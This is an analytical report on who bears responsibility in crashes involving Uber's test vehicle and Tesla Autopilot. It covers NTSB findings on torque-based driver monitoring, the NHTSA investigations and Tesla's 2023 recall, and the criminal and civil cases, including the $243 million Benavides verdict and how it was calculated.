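Vasquez had two phones in the car, and her defence depended largely on which one she had been looking at. Police and the NTSB concluded that she was watching *The Voice*, a television talent show, on her personal phone. Her lawyers said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was only listening to the show through the car's speakers, which Uber allowed. They said that the phone near her right knee was her work phone and that she was using it to follow messages from headquarters on Slack, which Uber required operators to monitor.

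The lawyers had some physical evidence for this. They said the cabin video shows her putting a black phone by her knee before the drive and reaching towards the passenger seat for the gold one after the crash. Data that police extracted from the phones showed the streaming application only on the gold one. The place where she had put the phone was out of the cabin camera's view, so the video cannot show what was on its screen.

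She gave NTSB investigators a different account. She said her personal phone had been in her purse and her company phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log recorded no such use. This discrepancy does not disprove her lawyers' version, but it makes her a less reliable witness to where the phones were.

If the lawyers were right, the Board's statement of probable cause identifies the wrong phone. The rest of the causal finding would hardly change, because the operator was looking away from the road in either case. The assignment of blame would change much more, because an operator who watches television is neglecting her job, while one who reads her employer's messages is doing a part of her job that conflicts with watching the road, and the employer created that conflict.

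The grand jury did not hear this version, according to the lawyers. A detective testified that Vasquez had looked towards her knee at least 166 times and had sometimes smiled or laughed. The lawyers complained that jurors also heard nothing about Volvo's disabled braking, the removal of the second operator, the Board's report or an Uber employee's call to police criticising the company's attitude to safety. In 2022 her lawyers wrote to the county attorney asking him to drop the case. Their letter, *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022), quoted the prosecutors' response to the 2021 motion, which was that Vasquez could present her account at trial and that they did not have to give a grand jury "every alternative theory of events".

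### The plea

Vasquez avoided a trial by pleading guilty on 28 July 2023 to a lesser offence, endangerment. Arizona defines this as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. According to the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023), the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation and ordered her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. The offence was "undesignated", which allows a court to decide later whether it counts as a felony or a misdemeanour.

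The two sides disagreed again about Uber's responsibility at the sentencing hearing, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Albert Morrison, for the defence, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said that Uber should share the blame. He argued that a crash was only a matter of time after Uber put her in the car without a colleague. Rachel Mitchell, by then the county attorney, called the sentence appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors.

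Both lawyers' descriptions are incomplete. When Uber took away Vasquez's colleague, it left her to record events on the tablet as well as watch the road. But according to the tablet's log, she was not recording events when the SUV reached Herzberg. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which phone she was looking at, or how closely a reasonable person in her seat would have watched the road.

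## Tesla Autopilot crashes in the safety board's reports, 2016 to 2020

Tesla customers who switched on Autopilot, the company's partial automation system, had to supervise it without special training. Their task was much like the one Uber had trained and paid Rafaela Vasquez to do in its test vehicle. Between 2017 and 2020 the NTSB reported on four crashes that happened with Autopilot on. It found each time that the driver had relied too heavily on the system, but it described the role of Tesla's design differently in each causal statement.

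### Hands as a stand-in for attention

Autopilot's two main functions were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held the speed the driver chose and slowed the car behind slower traffic, and Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. To check that the driver was paying attention, the car measured torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. The weight of resting hands was enough for the car to detect.

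If the car detected no torque on the steering wheel for long enough, it displayed a message to hold the wheel, then sounded a chime, then a louder one. If the driver did nothing, the car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Touching the wheel restarted the sequence. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), its report on a crash near Williston, Florida, the software in use in May 2016 displayed the first message after one to five minutes at speeds above 45 mph, depending partly on whether there was a car ahead. At 45 mph or below, the message appeared only on certain curves. A United Nations regulation for lane-keeping systems, due to take effect in 2018, set the first warning at 15 seconds and a controlled switch-off at one minute.

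The Board called torque a "poor surrogate" for attention, because driving depends mainly on vision and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. A light touch may also be too weak to detect. A driver who crashed in Culver City, California, said he had kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. The hands-on times below therefore show how long the car detected hands on the wheel, not how long the driver held it or watched the road.

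### Williston, May 2016

On a clear afternoon, a 40-year-old man was driving a Model S at 74 mph on US Highway 27A when an oncoming truck turned left across his path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and he died. The Board concluded that both drivers had a good enough view to prevent the crash. The car's driver did not brake or steer. His last input, nearly two minutes earlier, was to set the cruise speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. Police cited the truck driver for failing to yield. The truck driver had used cannabis at some point before the crash, but the Board could not determine whether it had impaired him.

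The car did not brake either. Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise traffic crossing the car's path, and no manufacturer that NHTSA contacted said it had designed its emergency braking to do so. NHTSA found no defect in the car, which had, in the language of the earlier inquiries, performed as designed.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time. The longest hands-off period between alerts was nearly six minutes, or almost seven miles at 70 mph. The message to hold the wheel appeared seven times and progressed to a chime six times, but never to the second chime. The driver was therefore responding to the warnings, but he could satisfy them with an occasional touch while hardly supervising the car.

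The driver was also using Autopilot on a type of road Tesla had not intended it for. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer was for "highways and limited-access roads". Traffic can enter and leave limited-access roads only by ramps, but Highway 27A had ordinary junctions. Christopher Hart, a member of the Board, pointed out in a separate statement that the warning was ambiguous, since 27A is arguably a highway. Tesla did not need to rely on the driver's interpretation of the manual, because its software already used map data to identify the type of road. The software classed 27A as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed a cruise speed of up to 90 mph there.

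### Culver City, January 2018

The second crash injured nobody. A Model S was following a large SUV or pickup at about 21 mph in the carpool lane of Interstate 405. A fire truck was parked across the lane ahead with its emergency lights flashing. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front moved right to go round the fire truck. Autopilot no longer detected anything ahead, so it accelerated towards the 80 mph the driver had set. It detected the fire truck half a second before the car hit it at 31 mph.

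The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel and never saw the fire truck. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, published in August 2019, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of the 29 minutes that Autopilot was on, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. The software would have warned him after three minutes if he had been following another vehicle at more than 45 mph, but traffic had slowed the car to below 25 mph, and at that speed Tesla allowed ten minutes without a warning.

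This driver did not believe that his car could drive itself, and he told investigators that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name for that reason. A salesman had shown him how to use the system, but he had not read the manual, where Tesla warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead had just moved out of the way.

### Mountain View, March 2018

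Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was travelling south on US Highway 101 in a Model X. As the car approached a left-hand exit, Autopilot steered it out of its lane and into the gore, the paved wedge between the main road and the exit ramp. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and Huang died in hospital. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

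Huang's injuries were worse because a previous crash had disabled the barrier's crash attenuator, a device that absorbs the force of an impact. The California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state's transport department had systemic problems in repairing such equipment promptly. The Board listed these failures separately, as contributing to the severity of his injuries but not to the crash.

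Twenty days after Huang's crash, the NTSB told Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in a letter that it was removing the company as a party to the investigation. Tesla's help was hard to replace because, as the Board had found in the Williston case, investigators could not retrieve or interpret the car's data without Tesla's own software. The Board had also found that this kept outsiders from verifying the results. Investigators still obtained data from Huang's car, which showed that both Autosteer and the cruise control had been on.

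### Delray Beach, March 2019

The fourth crash closely resembled the first. Before sunrise on 1 March 2019, a truck leaving a farm's driveway in Delray Beach, Florida, slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and began to cross US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. A Model 3 doing 69 mph hit the trailer and went underneath. The car's driver, aged 50, did not brake or swerve, and died. The car coasted another 1,680 feet.

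The driver had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the impact, according to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*. Levin (2019), in *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System*, reported that he was apparently not steering for the last eight seconds. His inattention differed from the Williston driver's because ten seconds is too short for anyone to lose concentration through long monitoring. If he was relying on Autopilot, he did so almost as soon as he had switched it on. The eight seconds without steering torque are weak evidence of inattention on their own, because they do not show where he was looking. His failure to react to a truck across the road is stronger evidence.

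### Where the Board put the design

The table gives each statement of probable cause in the Board's own order. The wording for the last crash comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Williston | The truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance | Autopilot's "operational design", which contributed to the driver's overreliance |
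| Culver City | The driver's lack of response, due to inattention and overreliance; Autopilot's design, which permitted him to disengage from driving; his use of the system against Tesla's guidance | None |
| Mountain View | Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations"; the driver's lack of response, due to distraction and overreliance | The car's ineffective monitoring of the driver |
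| Delray Beach | The truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance | Autopilot's design, which permitted the driver to disengage; Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use it; NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check for such limits |

The Board linked Autopilot's design to the Williston crash only indirectly, as a contributor to the Tesla driver's overreliance on the system, which led to his inattention. In the Culver City brief, the Board made the design part of the probable cause. BBC's *Tesla Autopilot design 'led to' crash* put that finding in its headline, although the Board had listed the driver's inattention first and had also cited his misuse of the system.

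The Mountain View statement puts the system's steering before anything the driver did or failed to do, most likely because Autopilot itself turned a car that was safely in its lane towards a barrier. No other driver helped start the crash, and a statement that began with Huang's lack of response would have left out the event he failed to respond to. At Williston and Delray Beach, Autopilot failed to detect a truck that another person had driven into the car's path.

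This explanation does not fit the Culver City crash perfectly. Autopilot also did something dangerous there, by speeding up towards a parked fire truck, but the causal statement does not mention it. The difference may be that the vehicle in front had revealed the hazard, or that an attentive driver could have coped, but the Board's wording does not make this clear.

Naming the system first is also a milder finding than it may seem. The Board named "the Tesla Autopilot system" rather than Tesla, and attributed the steering to "limitations" without calling it a malfunction. It moved the driver monitoring, which Tesla had chosen and could have designed differently, back down to a contributing factor.

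The Board issued its Delray Beach statement about a month after its hearing on Mountain View. It again listed the two drivers first, but it was harsher on Tesla than it had been in the Williston statement. It now found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the crash itself, and it cited "the company's failure" to restrict the system's use. It also named NHTSA, which Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) called an unusual step. The Williston and Delray Beach crashes were nearly identical, and the findings about the manufacturer and the regulator probably differed because of what happened between them. In 2017 the Board had asked manufacturers to restrict these systems to suitable roads, and asked NHTSA to find a way of verifying that they had. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA had done so when the Delray Beach driver switched on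 Autopilot eighteen months later.

### Warned drivers and foreseeable misuse

Tesla maintained that it had told drivers what to do. It instructed them in the manual to keep their hands on the wheel "at all times", and repeated the instruction on the dashboard whenever Autopilot sensed no hands for too long. After the Culver City findings, the company said that Autopilot "requires active driver supervision". It added, in a statement carried by Fortune (2019), that its monitoring repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility and prevents them from using Autopilot if they ignore the warnings.

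An attentive driver could probably have avoided each of the four crashes or made it less severe. The Culver City driver knew that he was supposed to supervise the car, and the danger of playing a game while driving at 70 mph is obvious without a warning in the manual.

The safeguard Tesla described was aimed at drivers who ignored warnings, but a driver could obey the warnings while paying very little attention to the road. The drivers in the data mostly did obey them. The Williston driver always responded before the second chime. In the last 14 minutes of his drive, the Culver City driver received four messages and one chime, put his hands on the wheel for a total of 51 seconds and kept Autopilot on throughout. Tesla had by then introduced a rule that three warnings would lock a driver out, but presumably most of his did not count because he had responded before the chime.

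The NTSB replied that a manufacturer has to design for predictable misuse of its product. Hart had made this argument in 2017. He wrote that very few owners read the manual, and that those who do may forget it or experiment to find the limits of the car's abilities. Airline pilots know that they still have a crucial role when an autopilot is on, but the public may think "autopilot" means that the car needs no help. He thought the crash showed what happens when engineers automate "because we can", without thinking enough about the person who has to use the result. Hawley had criticised Patriot's developers on much the same grounds.

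At the Mountain View hearing in February 2020, Board chairman Robert Sumwalt criticised what he called a "lack of system safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuses of technology" (The Nation Thailand, *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, 2020). A Board staff member told the hearing that Tesla had first released Autopilot as a "beta", a version still being tested and improved. Vice chairman Bruce Landsberg replied that if a system has known bugs, it is "probably pretty foreseeable" that somebody will have a problem with it (KQED).

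Drivers are still responsible for misuse that Tesla could foresee, and the Board cited overreliance in all four statements of probable cause. But foreseeability weakens the argument that a warning is enough. If Tesla could predict that some customers would use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, and its software could recognise such roads, then the software could have prevented this more easily and reliably than asking each customer not to do it.

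The Board has been less consistent about whether drivers misunderstood the system. In 2017 it found that the Williston driver's behaviour indicated "a lack of understanding of system limitations". In its 2026 report on Ford's BlueCruise, the Board wrote that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities had not been a factor in any of its earlier investigations of partial automation. The two findings may both be right, since a person can know a system well and still misjudge when it will fail. But the change in emphasis matters for the dispute, because better instructions would help only drivers who do not understand the limits. A driver who knows the limits is easier to blame, but instructions or warnings would do little to protect one who has learned from hundreds of uneventful miles that looking away usually has no consequences.

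### What Tesla and NHTSA did with the recommendations

In 2017 the Board made two recommendations to Tesla and five other manufacturers. It asked them to add safeguards limiting partial automation to the conditions it was designed for, and to find a better way to sense whether drivers were engaged. By August 2019 all of them except Tesla had written back about their efforts to sense engagement. At the Mountain View hearing, officials complained that Tesla had not responded and called its precautions "completely inadequate", according to The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech*. In 2026 the Board still classed one of the six manufacturers' responses on driver monitoring as unacceptable, but did not name the company.

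Tesla updated Autopilot in September 2016, four months after the Williston crash. The update cut the wait for the first message to two or three minutes above 45 mph and added the lockout. At lower speeds, however, it allowed ten minutes on roads it classed as suitable, and this setting was in force at the time of the Culver City crash. By August 2019 Tesla had reduced this to two minutes below 25 mph. These changes made drivers touch the wheel more often, but did not address the Board's objection that touching the wheel shows little about whether a driver is paying attention. Drivers could also still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

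After the Mountain View crash, the Board asked NHTSA to investigate whether Autopilot's limitations, the foreseeability of misuse and the ability to use it on unsuitable roads amounted to a safety defect. It also asked the agency to work with SAE on performance standards for driver monitoring, and then to require such monitoring in new Level 2 cars. NHTSA (2020) replied in June that it had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted "at this time". It noted that Level 2 technology is meant to assist drivers, not to relieve them of any responsibility or prevent them from breaking the law. It promised further research on driver monitoring.

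NHTSA argued at greater length against the 2017 request to verify manufacturers' limits on where their systems work, calling the task "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical". By law, federal vehicle standards must be objective and practicable. The conditions include speed, weather, light, traffic and type of road, and each manufacturer handles them differently and can change its approach overnight with a software update. If a system works only on mapped roads, NHTSA could not switch it on at a test track.

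This objection is reasonable against a single test for every system and condition. It is less persuasive for Williston and Delray Beach, where the problem was cross traffic on roads that a digital map can identify. Ford later restricted hands-free BlueCruise to suitable mapped highways, so at least one such limit was feasible. NHTSA also assumed, as Tesla did, that drivers will stay fully engaged because the definition of Level 2 requires it, while the Board argued that they predictably do not.

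By 2026 the Board considered NHTSA's response to the request for a defect investigation acceptable. It also credited NHTSA with research on driver monitoring, though the agency had still not set a standard. SAE had not replied to the request addressed to it, and NHTSA told investigators that SAE had shown little interest in the work.

### Spring, Texas, where the automation was off

The NTSB does not cite Autopilot in every fatal Tesla crash. On 17 April 2021 a Model S left a residential street in Spring, near Houston, hit a tree and caught fire. Local police said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, and the story spread widely as a possible failure of Tesla's technology (Shepardson and Jin).

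The physical evidence indicated that the car had a driver. According to Fortune (2023), the Board concluded that the 59-year-old man at the wheel had hit the front airbag, deformed the steering wheel and then apparently moved to the back seat. Within a month of the crash, the NTSB (2021) had tested a similar car on the street and found that Autosteer would not switch on there, because it needs lane markings and the road had none. The cruise control would work, but only up to 30 mph, and the crashed car had reached 67 mph. Data from the crashed car showed that the owner had never used Autopilot.

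In its statement of probable cause, which Mezha.Media quotes, the Board attributed the crash to the driver's excessive speed and his failure to control the car, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. The statement does not mention Tesla's automation. Investigators used the same kinds of evidence here as they had against Autopilot's design in the other cases, which gives some reason to trust both findings. The crash, in Spring, Texas, also shows that early assumptions can favour the driver. The public first suspected the automation, and the final report attributing the crash to the driver came almost two years later.

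### Ford's cameras and the 2026 report

The two BlueCruise crashes of 2024 tested the Board's earlier advice, because Ford had already adopted much of it by tracking drivers' eyes and restricting where the hands-free mode would work. The Board called Ford's monitoring an improvement on systems that rely only on steering-wheel torque, but it again listed the driver first in both statements of probable cause. It has listed the automated system first in only one of its six statements on crashes with partial automation switched on, the one for Mountain View.

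The crashes suggest that torque sensing was part of a wider problem. Any monitor needs a rule for deciding when a driver has done enough, and drivers can learn that rule. At Williston it required an occasional touch, and in San Antonio an occasional glance. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles*, Homendy cited a 2024 study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. The study found that drivers learn the sequence of a system's warnings and use the gaps between them for other activities.

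Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter rule. It expects a monitor to react when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and to reset only after the driver has looked at the road for two full seconds. The Board estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a car that met the European criteria should have identified him as distracted. It is less clear whether another alert would have helped, since he had already received two in that time.

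The Board asked NHTSA to require monitors that count a driver's glances over time and can distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It also questioned how much safety partial automation adds. The IIHS compared older Nissan and BMW models with and without partial automation, all of which had collision warnings and automatic braking, and found no reduction in crash rates from partial automation. It concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. The result may not apply to newer systems or to Tesla's. If it does, manufacturers cannot easily justify the risk of inattention by arguing that the systems prevent other crashes.

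Since July 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. This gap is not yet good evidence of which system is safer, because Tesla's cars automatically send the company data about most of its reported crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum post nearly two weeks later.

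In its 2026 report, the Board also moved beyond monitoring as the main remedy. It described "engagement by design", in which systems share the steering with the driver and hold the lane slightly less precisely. The driver can feel that the car is not handling everything, and research suggests that this keeps people more involved than a system that steers perfectly until it meets something it cannot handle. The benefit depends on the driver holding the wheel, so hands-free systems cannot provide it.

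## Tesla Autopilot before regulators, juries and criminal courts

The NTSB could only make recommendations about Autopilot, whereas NHTSA can order a recall, prosecutors can charge a driver and juries can award damages. Between 2017 and 2026 they reached quite different results, depending largely on whether they asked if the system had malfunctioned or if its design suited its users.

### The investigation that found no defect

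NHTSA opened its first Autopilot investigation in June 2016, seven weeks after the Williston crash, to determine whether Autopilot or the car's emergency braking might "not function as designed". It closed the case in January 2017. According to its closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), investigators identified no defect in either system and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed.

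Under US case law, a risk that comes from an owner's misuse can count as a safety defect if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, so NHTSA ordered Tesla to describe the kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had thought about drivers who might stop paying attention, fall asleep or become incapacitated while Autopilot was on. NHTSA accepted that the company's safeguards had dealt with any unreasonable risk, but it noted in a footnote to the same report that drivers do not always read the manual, so manufacturers have to "design with the inattentive driver in mind".

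NHTSA had some evidence for its conclusion. Most of the crashes it reviewed developed in less than three or four seconds, leaving little time for even a good monitoring system to regain the driver's attention. The Williston truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but NHTSA called distraction of that length "uncommon, but foreseeable".

NHTSA also calculated that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment had dropped by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. That figure is weak evidence of a safety benefit because the agency counted every mile driven after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had been driven at all before installation. The agency also noted that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

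### 956 crashes

In 2021, after several Teslas had hit emergency vehicles, NHTSA opened a second investigation with a different focus. It expanded the investigation in 2022 and closed it on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes the suspected problem as Autopilot controls that "may be insufficient to prevent crashes due to lack of driver engagement".

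Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The counts below come from NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| How NHTSA sorted the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
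| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little data | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside: Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla's more capable system | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. The frontal collisions were the deadliest, killing 14 people. For 109 of these collisions, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was at least ten seconds. Lapses as long as those NHTSA had called uncommon in 2017 therefore seem to have played a part in many of these crashes. The agency had also examined accidental switch-offs in 2017 and treated them as isolated events, but it now had 111 crashes of that type.

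These numbers include only drivers who crashed, so they don't measure how often Autopilot drivers stop watching the road. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically only when it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in just 18% of police-recorded crashes. But the data are good evidence about the monitoring system, because NHTSA found that drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling" Tesla's criteria for engagement. The Williston driver had also met the criteria and crashed, seven years before the last of these crashes.

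One of NHTSA's examples closely resembles Williston. In July 2023 a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. The agency concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, but had only weak checks that the driver was supervising it. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched itself off, whereas the other systems that NHTSA tested paused lane-centring and resumed it automatically. Tesla's approach could therefore discourage drivers from adjusting the steering.

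In NHTSA's view, weak checks and extensive control together produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The 2017 investigators had also used the word "foreseeable" but had accepted Tesla's safeguards as an adequate response.

### The recall, and whether it worked

NHTSA began presenting these findings to Tesla in October 2023. On 12 December the company filed a recall of all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with any version of Autopilot. It acknowledged in the filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it did not concur with the agency's analysis.

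The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists five changes:

- Drivers could choose to switch on Autopilot with one pull of a stalk instead of two. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering also switched off the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
- Autopilot monitored drivers more strictly when it approached traffic lights and stop signs off the highway.
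- It also monitored them more closely just after they had switched it on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings or needed too many of them could lose Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warnings became larger and moved higher up the screen.

None of these changes stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, which the NTSB had asked Tesla to prevent in 2017.

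On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, including crashes of all three types behind the recall, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Agency testers had also covered the cabin camera and could find no change in when the warnings began after the update. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while the car was moving.

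Twenty crashes do not show that the remedy failed, because there might have been 40 without it. To judge that, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the update, but it had published no conclusion from the query by early December 2026. Tesla counted 2,007,492 cars as remedied, or about 99%, in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is a very good result by the usual measure of a recall, but the share of cars that received the software does not measure whether their drivers now watch the road.

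NHTSA has since asked a similar question about Full Self-Driving, and in March 2026 it upgraded an investigation covering about 3.2 million Teslas. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system may fail in poor visibility to detect that its own performance has degraded and "to warn the driver appropriately". NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. If NHTSA finds a defect, part of the fault will be that the system did not warn drivers when they were needed.

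In July 2026 NHTSA closed a separate investigation into Teslas that braked suddenly for no visible reason, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". Again, it did not rule out a defect.

### A manslaughter charge for the driver

On 29 December 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, a suburb of Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Honda. Los Angeles prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. It was probably the first felony prosecution in the United States of a driver using a widely sold partial automation system. The charging documents did not mention Autopilot.

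At a preliminary hearing in 2022, a Tesla engineer testified that sensors indicated Riad had a hand on the steering wheel. The car's data also showed that nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. If the sensors were right, Riad was meeting Autopilot's test of driver engagement as he approached the red light. Tesla had not yet released a version of Autopilot that responded to traffic lights, so the system could work as designed and still run a red light.

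Riad pleaded no contest, which allows a court to convict without an admission of guilt, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. Because his case ended in a plea, as Rafaela Vasquez's did, no jury had to decide how much an automated system changes what can legally be expected of the person supervising it.

A criminal court cannot divide guilt between a driver and a manufacturer that has not been charged. Tesla's design might have been a reason for a lighter sentence, but it could not have made Riad, for example, two-thirds guilty. Civil courts can divide responsibility into shares, which is one reason a manufacturer's share is more visible there.

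### Two early verdicts for Tesla

Tesla won the first two Autopilot cases to reach a jury, both in California in 2023. In one, Justine Hsu said that her Model S had swerved into a kerb while Autopilot was on and that the airbag had broken her jaw. The jury awarded her nothing. Tesla had argued that she used Autopilot on city streets against its instructions, and jurors told reporters that the company had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself.

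The second case concerned Micah Lee, who died in 2019 when his Model 3 left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph and hit a tree. His estate and his two passengers, who were badly injured, said the car had steered itself off the road. Tesla replied that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on. The jury found by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect, defined as a departure from the intended design.

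In both cases the plaintiffs said that the car had malfunctioned, and they had to persuade a jury of this. NHTSA had also looked for a malfunction and had found none in 2017. The plaintiffs who later won against Tesla did not have to prove that the technology had malfunctioned.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

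McGee settled with Angulo and with Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to trial in federal court in Miami. They did not deny that McGee had been careless, but argued that the car's design was defective because it lacked a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in the way.

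In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), a faculty commentary, called the verdict a warning that the company's "blame the driver" strategy may not work with juries. That seems a fair reading of one verdict, although the jury assigned the driver twice as much blame as Tesla.

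The percentages are judgments about fault, not measurements of causation. The crash would probably not have happened if McGee had been watching the road. If the jury was right about the design, a better one would probably have prevented the crash too. His inattention and the design were then both necessary for the crash, and neither physically caused a third of it. Jurors had to compare how badly each party had behaved, and they do not have to give reasons. Another jury could reasonably have chosen 20% or 50% on the same evidence.

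### From 33% to $243 million

The jury first valued the harm, regardless of who had caused it. Hoodline (2026) reported a total of $129 million. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) put the award to Benavides's parents at $59 million, which leaves $70 million for Angulo. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owes 33% of these compensatory damages.

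| Damages | Jury's full figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | 0.33 × 59 = $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | 0.33 × 70 = $23.10 million |
| Compensatory total | $129 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla to pay | | $242.57 million |

The results match the $19.5 million and $23.1 million reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla does not have to pay the other $86.43 million, which corresponds to McGee's 67% share.

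Compensatory damages repay a loss that several people may have caused, so a court can divide them among those people. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct and deter others from behaving the same way. McGee's carelessness does not make Tesla's conduct less deserving of punishment, so the jury did not reduce the $200 million by his share. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and it requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used for an ordinary product claim.

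The widely reported 33% share of blame had a fairly small effect on what Tesla owes. Each percentage point added $1.29 million to its compensatory damages. Even if the jury had found Tesla wholly responsible, those damages would have been $129 million, well below the punitive award.

The percentage could have a larger effect through Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is usually three times compensatory damages. Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about which compensatory figure to multiply. Three times Tesla's $42.57 million share is $127.71 million, which would reduce the company's total bill to about $170 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so the award is within the limit on the plaintiffs' reading.

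### Tesla's appeal

Tesla had refused to settle the case for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that at the end of August 2025 the company asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict, or else to order a new trial or amend the judgment. Tesla objected, among other things, to jurors hearing public statements about Autopilot by its chief executive, Elon Musk. Bloom refused all three requests in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

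Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Tesla's supporters filed briefs in July, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) then listed the case as pending. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

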